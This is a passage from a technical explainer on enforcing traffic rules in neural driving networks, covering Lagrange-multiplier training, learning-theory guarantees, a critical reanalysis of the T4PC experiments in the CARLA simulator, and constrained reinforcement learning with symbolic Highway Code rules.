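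Signed values can also make the multiplier oscillate. With a step size of 4 in the example, λ jumps from 0 to 1.8 and the output drops to −0.70. The output is now 0.45 below the limit, so the next update returns λ to 0 and the output to 0.20, and the cycle repeats forever. In a real network, oscillation can occur with smaller step sizes because the network takes many gradient steps to respond. By the time it has learned to brake, the multiplier may already be too high.

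One remedy is a PI controller, where PI stands for "proportional-integral". The ordinary update adds up past violations, which is the integral part. The proportional part also responds to how the violation has just changed:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × e + κ × (e − previous e)), where e = g − ε

If the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and holds the multiplier back before the limit is reached. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on the cosine problem. Ordinary updates either oscillated around the solution or got stuck at an end of the interval. With a PI controller, x reached the correct value at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. This worked only when κ was large enough, so the developer also has to choose κ.

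The augmented Lagrangian is closely related. It adds the squared violation to the loss as well as the multiplier term. In the cosine problem, while the squared term is active, the loss becomes

cos x + λ(sin x − ε) + α(sin x − ε)²

Without the squared term at the end, the solution lies on the side of a hill or at its top, so gradient descent moves away from it. The squared term bends the graph upwards. When ε is 0.5 and λ has its correct value of 0.577, the second derivative at the solution is −1.155 + 1.5α. This is positive for any α above about 0.77, which puts the solution at the bottom of a dip, where gradient descent can settle.

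*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) compared this augmented method with ordinary multipliers on a dataset for predicting whether defendants reoffend. The constraint was that changing a defendant's recorded gender or race shouldn't change the predictions much. With the same settings, the augmented method had much steadier multipliers, and its final network was slightly more accurate and met the constraints better. The share of predictions that changed with gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%. Nobody has shown that this improvement carries over to a driving network, where there may be many more rules and the rule losses are noisier.

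Some limits are impossible for a network to meet, however the multipliers are updated. Suppose a network can't tell a red light from a green one in heavy rain, and two of T4PC's rules require an acceleration of at most −0.25 in the red frames and at least 0.25 in the green ones. The network has to give both kinds of frame the same output, so the two violations always add up to at least 0.5. With limits of zero, at least one multiplier will grow without bound, and its penalty will eventually outweigh the accuracy loss. Ramirez and colleagues consider such growth a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If it is, the developer has to improve the camera or the network, or accept a looser limit in the rain.

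### What a limit met in training promises on new data

A network that meets its limits on the training frames may still break the rules on new ones. Learning theory studies how far results on training data carry over to new data, and its standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this framework, a set of possible networks is learnable if, given enough examples, a training method can almost always find one whose loss on new data is close to the best achievable.

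Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend this to constraints. They require that, with probability at least 1 − p, the finished network satisfies two conditions on new data from the same source:

- Its accuracy loss is at most τ above the best that any network in the set could achieve while obeying the limits.
- Its average violation of each rule is at most τ above the limit.

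Here τ is a small tolerance and p is the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set. Their first theorem assumes that the losses are bounded. It states that if a set of networks is learnable without constraints, it is also learnable with them, by minimising the loss subject to the limits on the training data. The number of examples needed for each requirement is at least

C × (d + log(1/p)) / τ²

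where C is a constant and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns the set of networks can fit. Constraints don't change the form of this expression. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as many examples.

The formula is little help in choosing the size of a driving dataset. Suppose d is 20 million, which is plausible for a network with tens of millions of weights, and τ is 0.01. Then d/τ² is 200 billion frames, while the T4PC dataset had 400,487. Large networks often do much better on new data than bounds of this kind suggest, but the theorem doesn't explain why or guarantee that they will.

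Solving the constrained problem exactly isn't feasible for a neural network, so Chamon and Ribeiro also analyse training with multipliers. They assume that each loss is convex in the network's output (its graph has no dips other than the lowest one), that some network can satisfy every limit with a margin, and that the networks are flexible enough to approximate a wider, convex class of functions. Under these assumptions, the method can still meet the limits to within the tolerance, but its accuracy loss may have an extra gap that more data can't remove. This gap grows when the networks are less flexible or the limits are harder to satisfy.

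T4PC's distance to a permitted interval is convex in the output, but the product t-norm loss is not. For example, the loss for the rule that anything crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist is the "crossing" score × (1 − the "pedestrian" score) × (1 − the "cyclist" score). A limit on the violation rate isn't convex either, because each frame counts as either 0 or 1.

Chamon and colleagues extend the result to cases like these in their 2021 work on non-convex losses. Their main theorem covers tasks with a finite set of answers, such as labels, and assumes that no single input has a positive probability. Continuous outputs, such as acceleration, require a stronger assumption about how smoothly the losses change. Both cases also require the earlier conditions about flexibility and room within the limits.

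They also found a flaw in the simpler approach of enforcing the limits directly on the training data. Their counterexample has two candidate solutions, with true losses of 1/16 and 1/8, and the true limits allow both. The solution with the lower loss lies exactly on two of the limits. On any finite sample, random error moves one of those limits slightly inwards and rules that solution out, so training picks the worse one almost every time, however large the sample is. The 2020 theorem therefore doesn't hold as generally as its statement suggests, at least when the best solution lies exactly on its limits.

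Their guarantee ensures that training estimates the best achievable loss accurately, but not that the last network it produces obeys the limits. To get a guarantee about the limits, a developer would have to save the network from every round of training and pick one at random for each prediction. Boero and colleagues object in *AL-COLE* that storing and running so many models is impractical. It would also be strange for a car, because the saved networks could meet a limit on average even if some of them break it badly.

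*AL-COLE* gives a stronger theorem for the augmented Lagrangian, showing that more data can close the whole accuracy gap without any random choice. But the theorem requires every loss to be twice differentiable, which rules out sharp corners. T4PC's rule loss has a corner at the edge of the permitted interval, and the standard activation functions in ResNet34 have corners too, so neither fits the theorem without smoothing.

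This theory does not show that constrained training generalises better than a fixed penalty. The bound on the difference between training data and new data covers every network in the set, however it was trained, so it also applies to a network trained with a fixed penalty that has an average violation of 0.01 on the training frames. The advantage of constrained training is that it aims for a stated limit on the average violation on those frames.

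### Limits on average and at every input

The guarantees above mostly apply to averages. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies training problems in which the limit must hold for almost every input. Its method gives each training example its own multiplier. Examples that already satisfy the limit lose weight, and those that keep violating it gain weight, so training concentrates on the hardest cases.

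If the rule loss is never negative, limiting its average to zero is the same as limiting it to zero on every frame, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if practically all of them are zero. The two kinds of limit differ when the limit is above zero. In the earlier example, an average limit of 0.001 left room for eight frames of full acceleration at a red light, but the same limit on every frame would allow none.

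This stricter kind of limit is harder to learn, which Boero and colleagues show with a small example. It can be read as choosing one speed θ for all conditions, where x is the highest safe speed in a given condition, on a scale from 0 to 1:

minimise (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x

The objective pushes the speed towards 1, but x gets arbitrarily close to 0 in the data, so the only safe choice is θ = 0. A training method uses only a sample of the data, so it sets θ to the smallest x in that sample. If all values of x are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 samples is typically around 0.001, close to the correct value of 0.

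If dangerous conditions are extremely rare, so that the probability of x being below t is about e^(−1/t), the smallest of 1,000 samples is around 0.14 and the smallest of a million is around 0.07. A thousand times as much data only halves the error. Boero and colleagues show that learning can become arbitrarily slow if the dangerous conditions are rare enough. The multiplier for such a condition reflects how much it affects the solution divided by how often it occurs, so it becomes very large for conditions that matter a lot but almost never appear.

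Their solution is to clip the multipliers at a maximum value, γ. This restores a guarantee that more data helps, and they prove that it is equivalent to letting individual examples exceed the limit at a cost of γ per unit. The cheapest way to use that allowance is to exceed the limit by exactly the size of the violation. The relaxed problem is therefore to minimise the accuracy loss plus γ times the average violation, which is a fixed penalty. (For neural networks the two procedures can still end up with different results, because the equivalence between a problem and its multipliers is exact only in convex cases.)

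This weakens the contrast between constraints and penalties. A developer who requires a limit to hold in every frame may get multipliers that depend on a handful of unusual images. Clipping the multipliers avoids this, but gives up the limit in the rare conditions where the network has the most trouble meeting it. That may be a sensible compromise for a classifier, but for a car those conditions could include a pedestrian in dark clothing on an unlit road.

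Boero and colleagues tested the approach on a task unrelated to driving, in which a network predicts whether a group of AI agents will solve a programming problem. The problems came from a common source and a much rarer one. Compared with ordinary training, the clipped method improved accuracy on the rare source by 10.0% in relative terms and reduced it on the common source by 0.7%. A driving developer might welcome a similar trade-off, with better accuracy at rare junctions and slightly worse accuracy on empty roads. However, the experiment had no safety rules, and nobody has tried the method on camera data.

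### Assumptions that driving data breaks

These theorems assume that the training examples are independent draws from one source. Video frames aren't independent, because two frames half a second apart show almost the same scene. The earlier drive had 200 braking frames but only 20 stop signs, so its stop-sign data is closer to 20 independent examples than to 200.

Rules that rarely apply have the widest error bounds, because the bound for each rule shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples to which that rule applies. Chamon and colleagues give the same warning about minority groups in a dataset. With 200 relevant frames out of 10,000, the bound for the stop-sign rule is about seven times as wide as the bound for the overall accuracy loss, even before allowing for repeated scenes. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a network drives accurately but very little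 evidence that it stops at stop signs.

The assumption that some network can get strictly below every limit fails if a rule loss can't be negative and its limit is zero. This matters because Chamon and colleagues use the assumption to prove that the multipliers stay bounded. The sum of the multipliers is at most B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss and ξ is the amount by which some network gets below every limit. For squared error on T4PC's scale from −1 to 1, B is 4, so if a network can get below every limit by 0.01, the multipliers can't add up to more than 400. As ξ shrinks to zero, the bound becomes infinite. A small positive limit fixes this, but only if the network can perceive the scene well enough to get below it.

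The theorems also assume that training finds a nearly optimal network for each setting of the multipliers. Gradient descent often finds good networks, but nobody can check how close they are to the optimum. In practice, developers also update the multipliers long before the network has settled, for example after each pass through the data. Chamon and Ribeiro report good results from this shortcut but acknowledge that their convergence guarantee does not cover it.

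The most serious mismatch is between the recorded data and the road. Every bound here applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, so a network trained on dry city streets in summer has no guarantee for snow or for a country with different traffic lights. Even on the same streets, the data changes once the network is driving, because its errors affect its later inputs.

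## A complete training run: the T4PC experiments

T4PC combines scene-graph rules with a rule loss, masking and Lagrange multipliers. To test it, Toledo and colleagues trained a simple driving network and counted its violations on recorded frames. They also fine-tuned two existing systems, TCP and Interfuser, and had them drive in the CARLA simulator.

### From simulated drives to a trained network

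The first experiment followed these steps:

1. Software drove a simulated car through six CARLA towns, on 321 to 480 routes in each. For every frame, the researchers stored the front camera's image, the steering and the acceleration.
2. A plug-in built a scene graph for each frame.
3. A program checked each rule's precondition against the graph and its postcondition against the recorded steering and acceleration, then stored the answers.
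4. The program also checked that the data contained enough frames for each rule and that no two rules conflicted. The researchers added no altered frames in this experiment.
5. Training minimised the masked accuracy loss plus the six rule losses, each multiplied by its own Lagrange multiplier. The multipliers started at zero. After each pass through the data, each one rose in proportion to the total loss for its rule.
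6. The researchers tested the finished network on a town that it had not trained on.

*Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* describes the plug-in, which reads the simulator's internal state. The graphs were therefore exact, and every rule loss applied to the right frames.

The researchers trained the ResNet34-based network on five towns and tested it on the sixth, using each town as the test town once. They report a dataset of 400,487 frames, but their counts for the individual towns add up to 473,883. The smaller figure is the number of frames they used for training and testing when Town 01 was the test town. They tested on 9,056 of that town's frames and left the other 73,396 unused. Across all six towns, they tested on 54,730 frames.

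The researchers also trained a baseline network on the same frames with the accuracy loss alone. The baseline learned from every recorded answer, including those that broke a rule. T4PC's networks therefore differed from the baseline in two ways, the rule losses and the masking, and the researchers didn't test these separately. They also didn't train a network with a fixed penalty, so the experiments can't show whether multipliers work better than a well-chosen fixed weight.

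### Violations with one rule and with six

The table gives the total number of violations across the test frames. The researchers trained networks on each rule alone, on every set of two or four rules, and on all six. The figures for two and four rules are averages over the sets that include the rule in question.

| Rule | Baseline | One rule | Two rules | Four rules | Six rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
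| Brake if anything is within 10 metres ahead in the lane | 522 | 192 | 251 | 311 | 423 |
| Brake for a red or yellow light | 4,198 | 854 | 850 | 988 | 1,118 |
| Accelerate if the lane is clear for 25 metres and there is no red or yellow light or stop sign | 2,293 | 1,511 | 1,605 | 1,859 | 1,781 |
| Accelerate at a green light if nothing is within 10 metres ahead in the lane | 588 | 190 | 268 | 385 | 471 |
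| Don't steer right in the rightmost lane, except at junctions | 5,912 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Don't steer left in the leftmost lane, except at junctions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all six rules, the total number of violations fell by 72%, from 13,513 to 3,793. The researchers' headline figure is 67%. More than half of this improvement came from the rule against steering right. Violations of the other rules fell by 50%, from 7,601 to 3,793. The baseline never broke the last rule, so that rule provides no evidence either way.

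A red or yellow light applied in about a third of the training frames. If the same was true of the test frames, the baseline broke the red-light rule in roughly 23% of the frames where it applied, and the network with six rules broke it in roughly 6%. These rates don't measure how serious the remaining violations are, because an acceleration of −0.24 at a red light counts the same as full acceleration.

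The perfect result for steering right needs more scrutiny. The rule limits steering to the right to about five degrees. If that is the angle of the front wheels, a car with 2.9 metres between its axles can turn no more tightly than a circle with a radius of

2.9 / tan(4.9°) ≈ 34 metres

On a sharper right-hand bend, the car has to break the rule to stay in its lane. Toledo and colleagues say that obeying this rule involves detecting a curve to the right, so at least some of the relevant frames show bends. The network may have reached zero violations partly by learning to steer too little on those bends. This network never drove, so nobody saw how it would take one. The researchers didn't use either steering rule when they later fine-tuned TCP and Interfuser.

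Most of the acceleration rules worked less well in larger rule sets. Toledo and colleagues attribute this to competition between the rules, since two call for braking and two for acceleration. Distance is hard to judge from a single camera, and if the network can't distinguish a car 9 metres ahead from one 26 metres ahead, one rule pushes its output down while another pushes it up. When they trained the network only on the rule about accelerating in a clear lane, its accuracy loss rose noticeably, probably because it tended to accelerate in uncertain cases.

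Competition between the rules also changed which ones the network learned best. When trained on each rule alone, the network improved by 68% on the green-light rule and 34% on the clear-lane rule. With all six rules together, the improvements were 20% and 22%.

Accuracy on the recorded answers hardly changed. The accuracy losses for steering and acceleration worsened by an average of 0.27%. In his dissertation, Toledo reports that these losses improved in 77% of cases.

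### The towns where braking got worse

Toledo and colleagues conclude that training on several rules at once brings consistent benefits without making any rule worse. This is true of the totals, but the results for individual towns are less consistent. The table gives the number of times the network failed to brake for something within 10 metres:

| Test town | Baseline | One rule | Two rules | Four rules | Six rules |
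|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 01 | 132 | 27 | 34 | 45 | 25 |
| Town 02 | 98 | 28 | 38 | 40 | 46 |
| Town 04 | 38 | 14 | 29 | 36 | 70 |
| Town 05 | 97 | 53 | 44 | 41 | 32 |
| Town 07 | 133 | 61 | 99 | 141 | 227 |
| Town 10 | 24 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 23 |

With six rules, violations rose from 133 to 227 in Town 07 and from 38 to 70 in Town 04. The total across all six towns still improved by 19%, so a developer who checked only the total would miss that the network had become worse at braking for obstacles in these two towns.

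The researchers trained only one network on all six rules for each test town, so some of this could be chance. But in Towns 04 and 07, violations rose steadily as the number of rules increased, and the figures for two and four rules are averages over five and ten networks. A conflict between the rules is therefore the more likely explanation.

Three other results got worse with six rules. Clear-lane violations rose from 24 to 48 in Town 01 and from 94 to 156 in Town 02, and green-light violations rose from 63 to 94 in Town 01. When the researchers trained on one rule at a time, violations did not increase for any rule in any town.

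A single town can also account for most of a total. Of the 1,511 violations that remained after training on the clear-lane rule alone, 1,257 were in Town 10. Toledo and colleagues think that parked cars there caused the network to brake for cars that weren't in its lane.

### Longer training and its cost

The researchers also trained three networks on all six rules for 72 hours each, or 156 passes through the data. At the start, the networks made an average of 10,099 violations on validation frames. After 15 passes, the average had fallen 92.7%, to 742.

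This percentage is weak evidence of the rules' value because the starting point was a network that had barely learned to drive, and ordinary training would also have removed many of those violations. The 72% improvement over the baseline is a fairer measure.

The roughly 45,000 validation frames also came from the five towns the networks had trained on, and 742 violations is about 1.6 per 100 frames. In the towns the networks had never seen, the rate was 6.9 per 100, about four times as high. Some of this gap may be due to differences between the towns, but it suggests that how well a network complies in its training towns is a poor guide to how well it will comply in others.

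The average was lowest, at 364, after 63 passes. Toledo and colleagues describe this as a further improvement of 3.7 percentage points and consider the added computation high, since 63 passes took 21 hours and 15 took about five. But the longer training also halved the number of remaining violations, which could justify 16 more hours of computation for a rule about red lights.

Violations never fell below 364 in the other 93 passes. T4PC's multipliers can't fall, because it sets no constraint level above zero, so the remaining violations probably aren't due to too little weight on the constraints. The network may be unable to recognise some of the preconditions, or it may have started to memorise its training frames.

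Computing the rule losses took longer than one might expect. The median time per batch was 232 milliseconds for the baseline, 612 with one rule and 618 with six. In minutes, 15 passes took:

| | Baseline | One rule | Six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 78 | 206 | 209 |
| Loading images and labels (approximate) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 178 | 306 | 309 |

A batch took more than two and a half times as long with rules, but the whole run took only about 73% longer. Adding further rules took almost no extra time. Ramirez and colleagues measured increases of 5.2% and 1.6% for other kinds of constraint, which suggests that most of T4PC's extra time comes from its software. A rule loss needs only a few comparisons per frame, and the multipliers change only once per pass. The totals don't include building scene graphs and checking the rules before training.

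### Fine-tuning a finished network

Toledo and colleagues then trained each of the six baseline networks for 15 more passes with one rule at a time, and compared the results with baselines that had the same extra training without rules. The results were similar to those from training from scratch. Violations of the rule against steering right fell by 98%, from 5,923 to 93, and violations of the four acceleration rules fell by between 35% and 77%.

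Accuracy fell more. With the green-light rule, the acceleration loss was 15.3% higher than the comparison network's, whereas in training from scratch it had been 2.6% lower. The researchers suggest that the baselines had already reached a low accuracy loss, so any change to satisfy a rule raised it.

A 15% increase in accuracy loss could be harmless or dangerous. The loss rises if the car pulls away from a green light more quickly than the recorded driver did, though this may be no less safe. It could rise by the same amount if the car accelerated towards a queue. The researchers couldn't distinguish these cases using recorded frames, so they went on to driving tests.

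### TCP at stop signs

TCP ranked third on the CARLA leaderboard in June 2022, but Toledo and colleagues noticed that it often failed to stop at stop signs. They fine-tuned it with the two stop-sign rules, one for halting and one for setting off again. TCP's acceleration output has a maximum of 0.75, so each rule permits only one value, either maximum braking or maximum acceleration.

Of the 206,268 training frames, only 913 met the first rule's precondition and 481 met the second's. The researchers created 40,365 more by changing the recorded speed in about 1,400 original frames and reusing the images, so the new frames added many speeds but no new stop signs.

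According to the T4PC paper, T4PC used this enlarged dataset, while the comparison networks used the data collected from CARLA, apparently without the extra frames. If so, some of T4PC's improvement may have come from seeing more stop-sign examples rather than from the rule loss.

The researchers fine-tuned TCP for 5, 10 or 15 passes, training five networks with T4PC and five without it for each length. Each network drove ten routes in Town 05 five times, so each row of the table covers 250 drives. The driving score depends on how much of the route the car completes, with deductions for infractions. The other columns are averages per drive, and "blocked" means the car stopped and stayed stuck. The figures after ± are standard deviations over 25 runs, each covering all ten routes.

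| Passes | Training | Driving score | Stop-sign infractions | Vehicle collisions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accuracy only | 79.20 ± 4.34 | 0.98 ± 0.22 | 0.12 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 5 | T4PC | 81.09 ± 6.58 | 0.54 ± 0.20 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| 10 | Accuracy only | 78.37 ± 3.48 | 1.02 ± 0.17 | 0.11 ± 0.09 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| 10 | T4PC | 81.98 ± 5.16 | 0.59 ± 0.18 | 0.16 ± 0.13 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
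| 15 | Accuracy only | 75.99 ± 3.31 | 1.06 ± 0.19 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.01 ± 0.03 |
| 15 | T4PC | 81.81 ± 4.77 | 0.76 ± 0.23 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.02 ± 0.04 |

T4PC reduced stop-sign infractions by an average of 38%. After five passes, the cars committed about 135 infractions in 250 drives, compared with 245 without T4PC. But they also got stuck about 22 times, which never happened in the comparison drives. A rule that requires full braking whenever the car moves near a stop sign could easily cause this.

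Toledo and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning solves the problem, since after 15 passes T4PC's cars got stuck about as rarely as the others. But stop-sign infractions rose from 0.54 to 0.76 over the same period, so the reduction shrank from 45% to 28%. This increase is odd because the rules' multipliers can only have grown, and the researchers don't explain it.

T4PC's advantage in driving score also grew with longer fine-tuning, from 1.9 points to 5.8. Nearly all of this growth came from the comparison networks getting worse, while the T4PC networks stayed between 81 and 82. The driving score deducts points for stop-sign infractions, so part of the advantage counts the improvement in those infractions a second time.

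Toledo and colleagues conclude that T4PC can reduce the targeted violations while keeping a system's original driving capabilities. Their tables don't include a score for the released version of TCP, so they don't show whether fine-tuning with T4PC improved TCP's driving or only reduced the harm from further training.

### Interfuser at red lights

Interfuser ran red lights and hit pedestrians and other vehicles, so the researchers fine-tuned it with the four acceleration rules. They recorded 138,585 new frames for the fine-tuning. Each rule applied to between 9% and 35% of these frames, so the researchers didn't need to create any altered ones.

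They did need to change the step size for the multipliers, from 0.1 for TCP and the simple network to 0.001 for Interfuser, because higher values disrupted the accuracy losses. Developers would therefore still have to tune the step size, although they present multipliers as a way to balance the losses without tuning. As they write the update, the step size multiplies the sum of the rule losses over all frames, so a value that works for one dataset may be far too large for a bigger one.

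The driving tests followed the same design, with 3, 5 or 7 passes. A timeout means the car took too long to finish the route.

| Passes | Training | Driving score | Red-light infractions | Pedestrian collisions | Vehicle collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Accuracy only | 59.44 ± 8.33 | 0.44 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.26 | 0.22 ± 0.11 |
| 3 | T4PC | 58.40 ± 9.22 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.21 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.15 |
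| 5 | Accuracy only | 59.45 ± 8.35 | 0.43 ± 0.10 | 0.15 ± 0.11 | 0.53 ± 0.23 | 0.21 ± 0.15 |
| 5 | T4PC | 63.90 ± 8.33 | 0.24 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.27 | 0.17 ± 0.14 |
| 7 | Accuracy only | 60.15 ± 6.92 | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.15 | 0.52 ± 0.22 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |
| 7 | T4PC | 62.48 ± 9.16 | 0.19 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.10 | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 0.23 ± 0.17 |

After three passes, T4PC had almost no effect on red-light infractions, possibly because the multipliers had not had time to grow. After seven passes, it reduced them by 55%. The T4PC networks also had fewer pedestrian collisions than the comparison networks after seven passes, but their figure had hardly changed since the fifth pass, while the comparison networks' figure had nearly doubled.

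T4PC's cars hit other vehicles more often after all three lengths of fine-tuning, by about 17% on average. The researchers report these figures only in the appendix, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The increase is still worrying because one of the four rules requires the car to brake for anything close ahead. Two others require it to accelerate, which may have outweighed the braking rule.

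Timeouts rose from 0.14 to 0.23 per drive after seven passes. Toledo and colleagues suggest that the clear-lane rule is too vague to get Interfuser moving at junctions, where lanes overlap. They also suspect that errors in the network they trained to imitate Interfuser's controller added noise to the training.

### How much evidence 25 runs provide

For each comparison, the researchers used a t-test, which estimates whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They treated the 25 runs on each side as separate pieces of evidence, but those runs came from only five networks. If one network happened to learn stop signs well, all five of its runs would look good.

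In his dissertation, Toledo treats the 250 drives separately instead. The spread is much wider because some routes are harder than others. For example, stop-sign infractions after five passes are 0.54 ± 0.72 with T4PC and 0.98 ± 1.23 without it. TCP's improvement in driving score is significant only after 15 passes, whereas in the journal article it is also significant after 10. The 250 results aren't independent either, because they come from only five networks.

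A more cautious check is to assume that each side of a comparison has only five results, with the spreads in the tables above. At the usual 5% threshold, the reductions in TCP's stop-sign infractions after 5 and 10 passes are still significant, as are the reductions in Interfuser's red-light infractions after 5 and 7. TCP's reduction after 15 passes narrowly misses the threshold. None of the changes in driving score, collisions, blocked cars or timeouts is significant. So T4PC probably reduced the violations it targeted, but the tests can't reliably show whether the cars drove better or worse in other ways.

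All driving took place in one simulated town. The researchers excluded the ten test routes from training and validation, but both systems' validation data included other frames from the same town.

### A second test of the same networks

Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, tested some of these networks again as a comparison for a new method that corrects a car's commands while it drives. They picked one T4PC network and one comparison network at random for each system. Each drove the ten routes five times, which gives the following totals over 50 drives:

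| | TCP, accuracy only | TCP, T4PC | Interfuser, accuracy only | Interfuser, T4PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign infractions | 55 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-light infractions | 3 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| Vehicle collisions | 5 | 6 | 32 | 36 |
| Timeouts | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Average driving score | 76.86 | 78.23 | 59.41 | 64.05 |

TCP's stop-sign infractions fell by only 15%, a drop that could easily be due to chance over 50 drives. This is consistent with the earlier average reduction of 38% across five trained networks, but it shows how much the result can depend on which network a developer ends up with. A company would normally put only one trained network in its cars.

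Interfuser's red-light infractions fell by a third after it was retrained with T4PC, but its timeouts tripled. Toledo and colleagues say the network got stuck more often as a side effect of learning the rules.

The same group tested the same networks on the same routes, so this was not an independent replication. The group has published its code and the dataset for the first experiment, so other researchers could train new networks and add the missing comparisons with a fixed penalty and with masking alone.

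## Limiting violations while the model learns by driving

The T4PC networks learned from recorded frames and drove only during testing. In reinforcement learning, the network also drives during training, so it has to deal with situations caused by its own mistakes.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers trained a network on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving, combining imitation with reinforcement learning and simple rewards. They sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered well. In the most challenging ones, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38%, which still left up to 62 failures for every 100 that imitation alone produced.

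Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to larger driving networks, and some have tried to limit how often the networks break rules while learning.

### What a rule looks like when the network drives

Reinforcement learning can train a network on the red-light rule using a program that only returns true or false. The network chooses its actions partly at random, and training makes each action more or less likely depending on what followed, so the rule loss doesn't need a slope.

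The program can also check rules about the order of events, because it observes the whole drive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine, which moves between a few states as a task progresses and gives rewards that depend on its current state. For a stop sign, the machine could start in "not yet halted" and switch to "halted" when the car stops. It would then penalize crossing the line only in the first state. The network also needs the machine's state as an input, because the same image can require braking before the car has stopped and accelerating afterward. T4PC leaves out the stop-sign rule for this reason.

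Yan and colleagues also build a safe following distance into the reward, defined as the gap the car needs to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second and brake equally hard, and the car behind takes one second to react, the gap must be 25 metres. At 5 metres per second, it only has to be 5 metres. T4PC instead uses a distance of 10 metres at all speeds.

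The disadvantage is that a true-or-false result doesn't show which action caused the violation. A car may run a red light because it failed to brake three seconds earlier. The training algorithm has to identify such mistakes by comparing many drives.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard way to state a limit in this setting is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. At each time step t, the car is in a state sₜ and the network chooses an action aₜ. The simulator then returns a reward, a cost and the next state. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, write the problem as

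maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

- r is the reward, for example for progress along the route.
- c is the cost, for example 1 when the car runs a red light and 0 otherwise.
- γ and γ_c are discount factors, usually slightly below 1, which give later steps less weight.
- E is the average over the drives that the network would produce, including the random behaviour of other traffic.
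- d is the constraint level, which researchers in this field call the cost limit.

This has the same form as the constrained problem for recorded data, but both averages now depend on where the network drives. For example, a network that learns to avoid difficult junctions changes the data it learns from.

### One round of training

A Lagrangian policy-gradient method repeats the following steps:

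1. The current network drives a batch of routes in the simulator, choosing its actions partly at random.
2. A program records the reward and the cost at every step.
3. For each action, training estimates how much more reward and how much more cost followed than the network usually gets from that state. These differences are the reward advantage Aᵣ and the cost advantage A_c.
4. Training combines them as A = Aᵣ − λA_c, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive A more likely and actions with a negative A less likely.
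5. It raises λ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

Suppose running a red light saves time worth a reward of 1, while stopping earns nothing. Running the light costs 1, and the limit is 0.01, or one light in 100. The network currently runs 40 lights out of 100, λ is 0.5, and the multiplier's step size is 2. Running a light brings 0.6 more reward than average and 0.6 more cost, so its combined advantage is

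A = 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

This advantage is positive, so the first round makes running red lights more likely. But the multiplier then rises to 0.5 + 2 × (0.40 − 0.01) = 1.28. If the network still runs 40 lights in the next round, the advantage is 0.6 − 1.28 × 0.6, which is about −0.17. Training then makes running them less likely.

Suppose the developer subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.5 from the reward for each red light the car runs. If the time saved adds 1 to the reward, running a light still earns 0.5 more than stopping, so the network learns to run every red light. Any penalty above 1 would teach it to stop, but to set the penalty the developer would need to know how much reward the saved time adds, which varies between junctions on a real route.

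### Teaching a model the UK Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and outputs both driving commands and a written explanation. They expressed parts of the UK Highway Code as three rules:

- **Safe speed:** the car must stay below the strictest of four limits, which depend on the road layout, nearby road users, the weather and visibility.
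- **Following distance:** the car must keep at least a basic stopping distance, multiplied by the largest of four factors for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle.
- **Road-user priority:** the car must start to slow down when someone else has priority, such as a pedestrian at a zebra crossing.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate an automated driver in the CARLA simulator, using about 20,000 images. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning for 15 passes. For each recorded image, the model proposed four slightly different actions, and the researchers used a simple formula for vehicle motion to project where each action would take the car a short time later. A second vision-language model, which they didn't train further, described the scene. A logic program used this description to decide which rules applied and whether each action obeyed them.

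An action scores +1 for each applicable rule it obeys and −1 for each it breaks. The reward is the average of these scores, plus 0.05 times the share of rules obeyed, minus the squared distance from the automated driver's action.

The method therefore treats the rules as rewards rather than constraints. It has no cost limit or multiplier, and the weight on the imitation penalty is fixed at 1. If only one rule applies, obeying it instead of breaking it is worth 2.05, which exceeds the imitation penalty for almost any departure from the automated driver's action. If three apply, each is worth about 0.68, so changing the throttle by more than 0.83, on its scale from 0 to 1, to obey one of them would lose more than it gained. The score also ignores severity, so exceeding the safe speed by 1 mph scores −1, the same as exceeding it by 40 mph.

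### Three ways to compare four actions

The researchers compared three algorithms. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group's average reward from each action's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but skips the division. GDPO applies both steps separately to the rule score and the imitation penalty.

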